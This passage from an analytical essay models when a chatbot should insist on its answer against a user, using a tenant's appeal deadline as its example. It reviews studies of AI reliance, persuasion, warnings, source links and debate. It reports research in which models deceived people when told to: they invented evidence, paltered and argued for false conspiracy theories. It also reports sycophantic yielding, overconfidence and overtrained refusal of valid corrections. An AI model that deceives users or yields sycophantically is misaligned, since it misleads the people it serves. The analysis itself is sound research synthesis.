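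Doubling s_T and s_F doubles the benefit, the harm and the difference between them. It does not change the break-even q, which depends on s_T and s_F only through their ratio. The break-even q is 0.5 when a false conversion costs 100, and about 0.952 when it costs 2,000. With a q of 0.9, this model is reliable enough to insist in the first case but not the second, however persuasive it is.

Extra persuasive power is therefore useful in a model that insists only when q is above the break-even point, but in a model that insists on everything, it increases the losses wherever mistakes do serious harm. Even where insisting is worthwhile, the expected harm doubles, and it falls on different people from those who receive the corrections.

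The break-even point also depends on which side the model takes. Suppose the chatbot says one month and the tenant believes she has two. If the chatbot is right, persuading her saves 2,000, and if it is wrong, she rushes an appeal and loses 100. The break-even q is now about 0.05, so the chatbot should argue for the shorter deadline even if it is probably wrong. To argue for the longer one, it would have to be more than 95% likely to be right. L is larger still when a loss is irreversible or when the same error misleads many users.

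*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar rule for testing models. Testers would tell the model how confident it must be to answer and deduct a matching number of points for a wrong answer, such as 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. Those targets are the break-even values of q when L/G is 1 and 9 respectively and s_F equals s_T. The model's persuasiveness doesn't affect its score, though, because testers grade the answer itself. Persuasiveness does matter when a user makes the final decision, because a wrong answer then does harm only if the user accepts it.

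### Relying more and relying better

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have developed measures close to s_T and s_F. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of an AI classifier that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured how often people who were wrong changed their answer after correct advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer despite incorrect advice.

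Some participants also saw highlights on the words that influenced the classifier. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming that a false conversion does five times as much harm as a correction does good.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | s_F/s_T | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
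| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The highlighting made people more willing to accept correct advice and barely changed how often they accepted wrong advice, so the break-even q fell slightly. The evidence is thin, because the increase for correct advice was only just statistically significant. The classifier also could not argue back, but its errors were its own, which makes this experiment closer to honest error than most persuasion experiments.

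*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's advice, and did not detect a difference in this effect between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Taking longer to decide may make people less likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at keeping their own right answers but less likely to accept right advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the general point that someone who strongly resists AI may avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections.

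How often people follow an AI is therefore separate from how well they choose when to follow it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven. Someone who follows the AI on seven decisions could get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the ten right, depending on which seven. If they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they would average 58%, and would do better, at 70%, by always following it. More persuasion would help this person if accepting a wrong answer were as harmful as rejecting a right one, but it would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were 20 times as harmful.

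Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

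Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The loss is measured against an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI is to be right on each question, so no real user could recover all of it. Still, the result suggests that helping people recognise an AI's mistakes would achieve more than changing how much they trust it overall.

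Scaling s_T and s_F by the same factor changes how often users follow the model, while a fall in s_F/s_T means they are better at telling when to follow it.

### When persuasion raises the break-even point

The break-even q stays the same only if s_T and s_F grow by the same factor. Suppose a false conversion does five times as much harm as a correction does good, and users are 40% as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The break-even q is then 2/3. If a more fluent model makes users equally likely to accept either, the break-even q rises to 5/6.

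A model that is right in 75% of disputes would fall between those two values. With G at 100, L at 500, s_T at 0.5 and s_F at 0.2, insisting has an expected value of 12.5 per dispute. If s_F rises to 0.5, the expected value falls to −25.

One reason to expect such a rise is that neither probability can exceed 1. If a model already persuades nearly everyone when it is right, making it more persuasive can only increase the number of people it persuades when it is wrong.

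*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most useful figures because it counts people who changed their answers. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on science, probability and logic, and discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers instructed the AI advisers, GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, to argue for an assigned answer and allowed them to lie.

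To separate the effect of whether the model was right from the effect of its earlier record, the researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the two were unrelated and the participant initially disagreed with the model. Participants ended up choosing the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap depended on how confident the participants had been. The table shows the rates predicted by the researchers' statistical model. The break-even q again assumes that L is five times G.

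| Participant's initial confidence | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | s_F/s_T | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Some of these people would have switched anyway, but subtracting an estimate of their number hardly changes the ratios. Unsure people accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. The tenant was unsure, so her doubts would do little to protect her.

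Correct answers had a much larger advantage in a different comparison from the third experiment, between participants who talked to the model and those who saw only a message stating its answer. In the first four rounds, among people who never learned the correct answers, conversation raised acceptance of right answers from 25% to 81%, and of wrong answers from 32% to 48%. Arguing added 56 percentage points when the model was right and only 16 when it was wrong. The ratio of the second gain to the first is about 0.3, which would put the break-even q at 0.59.

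That estimate is less certain because each participant's model was either right in all four rounds or wrong in all four, so its behaviour in earlier rounds may have affected the later ones. The gap was also small in the first conversation (65% against 59%). In the final round, the model always argued for a wrong answer against people who were on average 95% confident in the right one, and conversation still raised its success rate from 17% to 42%.

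A good record can also make a model's errors more persuasive. Among people who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% accepted a false answer in the final round from a model that had been right four times, compared with 21% from one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. If a model's error rate in disputes fell from 20% to 5% while s_F rose from 0.21 to 0.67, its errors would fall by three quarters but the expected harm would fall by only a fifth.

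Participants in *Raising the Stakes* tended to accept more wrong advice when the stakes were higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, s_F is highest in the disputes where L is largest.

In the formula, a person is either converted or not, but people often act only once their belief passes a certain level. Suppose a cautious tenant files within a month unless her belief in the two-month deadline is at least 70 out of 100. The table shows her final belief in that deadline and what she does.

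| How far the chatbot moves her | It wrongly says two months, and she starts at 35 | It rightly says one month, and she starts at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 45, files in time | 65, files in time |
| 20 points | 55, files in time | 55, files in time |
| 40 points | 75, misses the deadline | 35, files in time |

A shift of 10 points is enough for a true argument to save her, and a shift of 20 points changes nothing. A shift of 40 points adds no benefit but makes the false argument harmful. A small shift could harm a less cautious user, and extra persuasive power would matter less for them.

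### When the model is less reliable than it seems

Persuasive power can also make insisting worse without changing the break-even point. In the 19-model UK study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Suppose such a method doubles s_T and s_F from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers q from 0.9 to 0.8. With G at 100 and L at 500, the break-even q stays at 0.83, but the model's q is now below it, so the expected value of insisting falls from 8 to −8. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of claims that models made in political arguments, so their results don't show how much q would fall on a factual question, or whether it would fall at all.

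A model's confidence can also differ from its accuracy. Suppose G is still 100 and L is still 500, and the model is 95% confident in disputes where it is right only 80% of the time.

| s_T and s_F | Value of insisting if q were 0.95 | Actual value, with q at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 28 | −8 |

The more persuasive the model, the more harm its overconfidence does. If L were only 100, insisting would still be worthwhile at a q of 0.80, though less so than the model's confidence implied. Overconfidence leads to the wrong decision only when the break-even point lies between the true q and the model's estimate.

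This kind of misjudgement does occur. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that a physician's disagreement could change GPT-4o's clinical decisions. The model reported an average confidence of 91.5 after wrong decisions and 92.0 after right ones. A rule that used this confidence to decide when to insist would make the model insist on wrong decisions almost as often as on right ones.

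Even an informative confidence estimate helps only if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this by letting Google's Gemma 27B decline to answer questions. When given a confidence threshold for answering, the model declined more often if the threshold was higher or its confidence was lower. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, since a one-point rise in confidence offset only about two thirds of a one-point rise in the threshold. When given no threshold, it usually answered if its confidence was above about 39%. That would be far too low for a dispute like the tenant's, which needs 95%, although declining to answer is a different choice from giving way to a user.

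### Shifts, degrees of firmness and the cost of yielding

Most persuasion experiments report results as points on a scale, but the formula requires the chance that a person changes their answer or does something different. Jones and colleagues recorded both, and a larger shift in confidence didn't always mean that more people chose the model's answer. In the final round of their first experiment, confidence moved 33 points toward the model's answer and 79% of people chose it. In the conversations of the third experiment, confidence moved 39 points, but only 42% chose it.

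The difference comes mainly from people who would have switched anyway. Participants in the first experiment had been very unsure, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have chosen the other answer by chance, compared with 3% in the third. Subtracting those figures leaves an added chance of switching of about 39 percentage points in both experiments, close to the shifts in confidence. This supports using scale points as a rough guide on two-option questions, though they are a poorer guide when someone, like the cautious tenant, acts only when highly certain.

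The formula also applies to milder replies, such as disagreeing gently or stating the answer once and stopping. It can compare any two replies if s_T and s_F stand for the added chance of persuading the user with the firmer one. If softer wording reduces s_T and s_F by the same proportion, a softer argument is never the best choice on average, because the model does more good by arguing fully above the break-even point and by not arguing below it. A softer argument is better only if it lowers s_F by a larger proportion than s_T.

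*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models replying to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba tended to obscure their corrections with agreeable or indirect phrasing. How a correction was structured and worded was related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. Some models that appear to insist may therefore have a low s_T, and their users may miss corrections that plainer wording would have conveyed.

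Yielding also harms people, and the formula includes that harm because a model that yields gives up the whole expected benefit of arguing. In the example with a q of 0.9 and equal costs, yielding avoids an expected harm of 2 but gives up an expected benefit of 18. The loss is greater if the model also tells a mistaken user that they were right, because that may strengthen the mistake. s_T and s_F should therefore compare arguing with what the model actually says when it yields.

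Conceding can greatly reduce a model's influence on the user's answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with the model eventually chose its assigned answer 71% of the time when it held firm and 8% when it conceded. That gap overstates the effect of conceding, because the model conceded mostly when users resisted false answers that were hard to defend.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models abandoned between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgements when users made false counter-claims. Training models to resist users can also make them reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections. *Sycophancy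 Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training should make models yield less often without good reason, while keeping them able to change their answers when a user offers real evidence.

A model can also reconsider before it decides whether to insist. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write a reply before giving its final answer. The challenge raises accuracy whenever a, the model's accuracy before the challenge, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. A model that is usually right gains less from reconsidering because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones it could abandon.

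| Longest reply allowed to Qwen3-4B | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy | Share right among answers it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens (short pieces of text) | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points | about 67% |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points | about 75% |

The last column is calculated from Lee's rates. Before the challenge, about 66% of the answers were right. When models had room for only a short reply, they kept right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. With a longer reply, the odds that a kept answer was right rose from about 2 to 1 to about 3 to 1. If users accepted right and wrong answers equally readily, insisting would then be worthwhile even when a false conversion did nearly three times as much harm as a correction did good.

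Lee tested only small models, and the challenge gave them no information, whereas the tenant mentioned her neighbour's experience. In her dispute, q should be the chance that the chatbot is right given what she has just said. A chatbot that explains away the neighbour's case without weighing it is using an outdated q.

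## What reduces the harm without silencing a model that is right?

A warning that made everyone ignore chatbots would have saved the tenant from the false deadline, but it would also have stopped other tenants from accepting correct ones. A better measure weakens arguments for false conclusions more than arguments for true ones, which lowers the ratio s_F/s_T. A measure that weakens both equally also reduces the benefit when the model is right.

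Few experiments have tested the same safeguard on both true and false arguments. Some of the clearest results come from models that researchers told to argue for something false, so they apply less well to models that are wrong by mistake.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence. They instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. Each of the 818 participants was unsure about a conspiracy theory, and the model argued for or against it, as before. The table compares the results with those of the second experiment, in which the same model was allowed to lie.

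| | Free to invent evidence | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when promoting a theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when debunking one | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when promoting | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about 60% of the promoting effect, while the small drop in the debunking effect could easily be due to chance. If points on the scale roughly track how many people change their minds, s_F/s_T fell from 0.92 to 0.41. If a false conversion does five times as much harm as a correction does good, this drop lowers the break-even q from 0.82 to 0.67.

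The two columns come from separate samples, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But a difference between the samples would probably have changed the debunking effect too.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory, it didn't argue for it. It often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other conversations it argued for the theory, but with only 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments contributed at least as much.

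The remaining effect seems to come from paltering (misleading people with true statements), since belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate.

### Refusals and corrections

In the fourth experiment, the prompt again allowed models to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. The share of participants who would probably post something supporting the theory fell by 20.8 percentage points, so an attempt to use this model to spread conspiracy theories would have backfired.

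The other models' ordinary safeguards gave much less protection. Gemini 3 Pro promoted the theory in 88% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. A commercial model can behave as GPT-5.2 did, but developers can't assume that their own models will. GPT-5.2's behaviour also has a drawback when a conspiracy theory is true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true, so a model that rejected them all would occasionally have been wrong.

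Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the damage. After a model had promoted a theory, participants read that it might have lied to them and then talked with a second model that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below that initial level. The participant whose belief in chemical spraying had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

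In the fourth experiment, people whose model had debunked a theory also had a corrective conversation, and the debunking effect remained. Corrections therefore seem to favour true conclusions. But the corrections came immediately after the persuasion, and the researchers had just told people that the AI might have misled them, so the results don't show how well a correction would work weeks later or without that warning.

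### Why an honest mistake is harder to stop

A model can follow an accuracy instruction only if it can identify which of its claims are false. GPT-4o identified enough of them to cut its false claims by three quarters. The tenant's chatbot could not identify "two months" as false, because that was already its best answer. An accuracy instruction might have removed some doubtful supporting claims, but it would probably have left the deadline unchanged. Refusals have the same weakness, since GPT-5.2 had to identify a theory as false before it could argue against it.

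The corrections depended on researchers who already knew which conversations were misleading because they had assigned them. They gave the second model a full transcript and the first model's instructions. Nobody had flagged the tenant's conversation. A company could have a second model check every answer, but that model might make the same mistake, and if it were instructed to find fault, it would also criticize correct answers.

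For honest errors, then, much depends on what the user sees and does.

### Warnings and labels

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether such disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information.

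AI labels on written policy messages do no better. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that messages with an AI label and messages with no label differed in persuasive effect by only 0.1 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should hide its goal. This cut the shift to 6.3 points, and people argued back more. But a chatbot that is wrong by mistake has no such instructions to reveal, so a truthful notice would say that it was trying to help.

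In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning on 3,208 Americans who talked about politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5. The warning was that language models can sound confident, sometimes make honest mistakes, and may have instructions to persuade. By their main estimate, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

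The reduction may be smaller than that percentage. It averaged 2.1 points, which would be about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently.

The warning didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected them specifically from political persuasion. But the warning could still have made people resist good arguments. The experiments used contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so we can't tell from them whether people became better at rejecting false conclusions.

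DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) show in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that warning people about a model's bias can make it less persuasive when it is right. They asked 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to correct one of these beliefs, with instructions to stay truthful. Some participants had first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and had seen a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This weakened the correction by 28%. Without any warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

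If a warning halved both s_T and s_F, it would halve the value of insisting. In the earlier example of a model that is right in 90% of disputes, that value would fall from 16 to 8 when mistakes and corrections matter equally. With the tenant's much larger possible loss, it would rise from −22 to −11, but the warning helps her only because the model shouldn't have been insisting.

### Teaching people to be sceptical

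In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with solutions ChatGPT had written, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others had read only a short general introduction.

| | Short introduction | Longer text on AI |
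|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted a right solution | 80.9% | 63.2% |

Only the drop in accepting right solutions was statistically significant. The sample is far too small to show that such lessons generally do more harm than good, but here the students seem to have become more sceptical without getting better at spotting mistakes.

Other results are mixed. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the Paderborn University research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which people classified images with advice from an increasingly unreliable AI. They tended to perform worse when urged to be sceptical. However, Puppart and Aru cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) for evidence that reminders to verify an AI's answers can reduce both kinds of mistake. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that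 AI literacy training helped students manage their use of a language model in a science task. Practice at checking answers may help more than general advice to be careful, but these experiments differ too much to show that.

Warnings may also fail to protect people from a model that yields. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but they remained just as convinced that they had been right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. So a developer who makes a model yield more often can't count on a warning to prevent the harm.

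### Sources, length and confidence

The evidence for links to sources is better than the evidence for warnings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight two-choice factual questions after seeing an AI's reply to each. The researchers made half of the replies wrong and varied whether each reply included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

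| Reply | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many of the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Adding sources to an answer with no explanation had the effect a good safeguard should have, raising agreement by 6 points when the answer was right and lowering it by 10 points when it was wrong. Sources had similar but smaller effects when the answer already came with an explanation.

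But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and gave sources, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% of those who didn't. The people who checked may already have been more careful, though.

The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate pages, so they could expose a wrong answer. A mistaken chatbot may instead link to a page that seems to support its mistake. The tenant's chatbot cited a real housing rule that didn't apply to her, and she might not have realized that from reading the rule. A link to the official page on appeal deadlines, with a request to check the date there, would have been more useful. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents preferred specific requests such as "double-check for accuracy" to general statements that AI can make mistakes,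 though this doesn't show how many would do the checking.

The effect of shorter replies is harder to judge. Making the AI write as slowly and briefly as human debaters removed its lead over them, but short replies debunked conspiracy theories at least as well as long ones. Neither experiment compared true and false conclusions. If a false case depends on many claims and a true one on a few good facts, shorter replies would favour the truth. But removing the explanation altogether could do the opposite. In the table, agreement with answers that had no explanation or sources fell by 11 points when the answers were right and by less than 5 when they were wrong.

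*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." also made users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on how the model expressed its doubt. If a model hedged every answer, users would probably accept fewer right ones too, so hedging helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

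Even a rough estimate of how likely it is to be right could help a model do this. In the earlier invented example, a model that insisted only when its confidence was high would stop arguing for 56 wrong answers and 20 right ones. It could express doubt about those 76 answers without agreeing that the user's objection was correct. None of the experiments above tested this in a dispute with a user.

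### Hearing the other side

Another approach is to give people an argument against the model's answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in nearly 900 sessions. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two copies argued for opposite answers. Participants could question the models in both cases.

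Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while with a single adviser it changed from 61.4% to 60.0%. The benefit of debate was clearest among participants who held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and debate had no statistically significant advantage among those sceptical of them.

The next table uses the results for mainstream participants to estimate what debate would do in 100 disputes with a model that is right in 90 of them. It gives each correction a value of 1 and ignores people who would have changed their answers anyway.

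| | One adviser who disagrees | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People who start wrong and end right | 77.5% | 43% |
| People who start right and end wrong | 60.5% | 13% |
| Net value if a false conversion costs 1 | 64 | 38 |
| Net value if a false conversion costs 20 | −51 | 12 |

Debate weakened true persuasion, but it weakened false persuasion much more. If a false conversion does as much harm as a correction does good, debate is worse than a single adviser who is usually right, because it leaves more mistaken people uncorrected. But when a false conversion does as much harm as the tenant's, debate turns a large loss into a small gain. These estimates are rough, since the single-adviser figures come from only 40 and 76 sessions.

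Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit on unfamiliar scientific subjects. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser brought no improvement. But the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still low. A confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate as a group added nothing.

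A company might prefer to have another model judge the debate so that users don't have to read it. Carro and colleagues found this unreliable. When no beliefs were assigned beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance.

In both experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue. The best evidence on errors that models make without being told to argue for them is still the experiment by Si and colleagues, where explanations for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes but made its right answers less useful. Because ChatGPT was usually right, showing both sides would reduce accuracy overall. By their figures, it would be worthwhile only if the harm of accepting a wrong answer were more than about 2.4 times the benefit of accepting a right one.

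The tenant's possible loss is well above that level. A chatbot could reserve the opposing argument for cases like hers, where acting on a wrong answer would be expensive. Without having to detect its own mistake, it could give two months as its answer, set out the best case for a shorter deadline (including her neighbour's experience), and ask her to check the official date before relying on the extra month.
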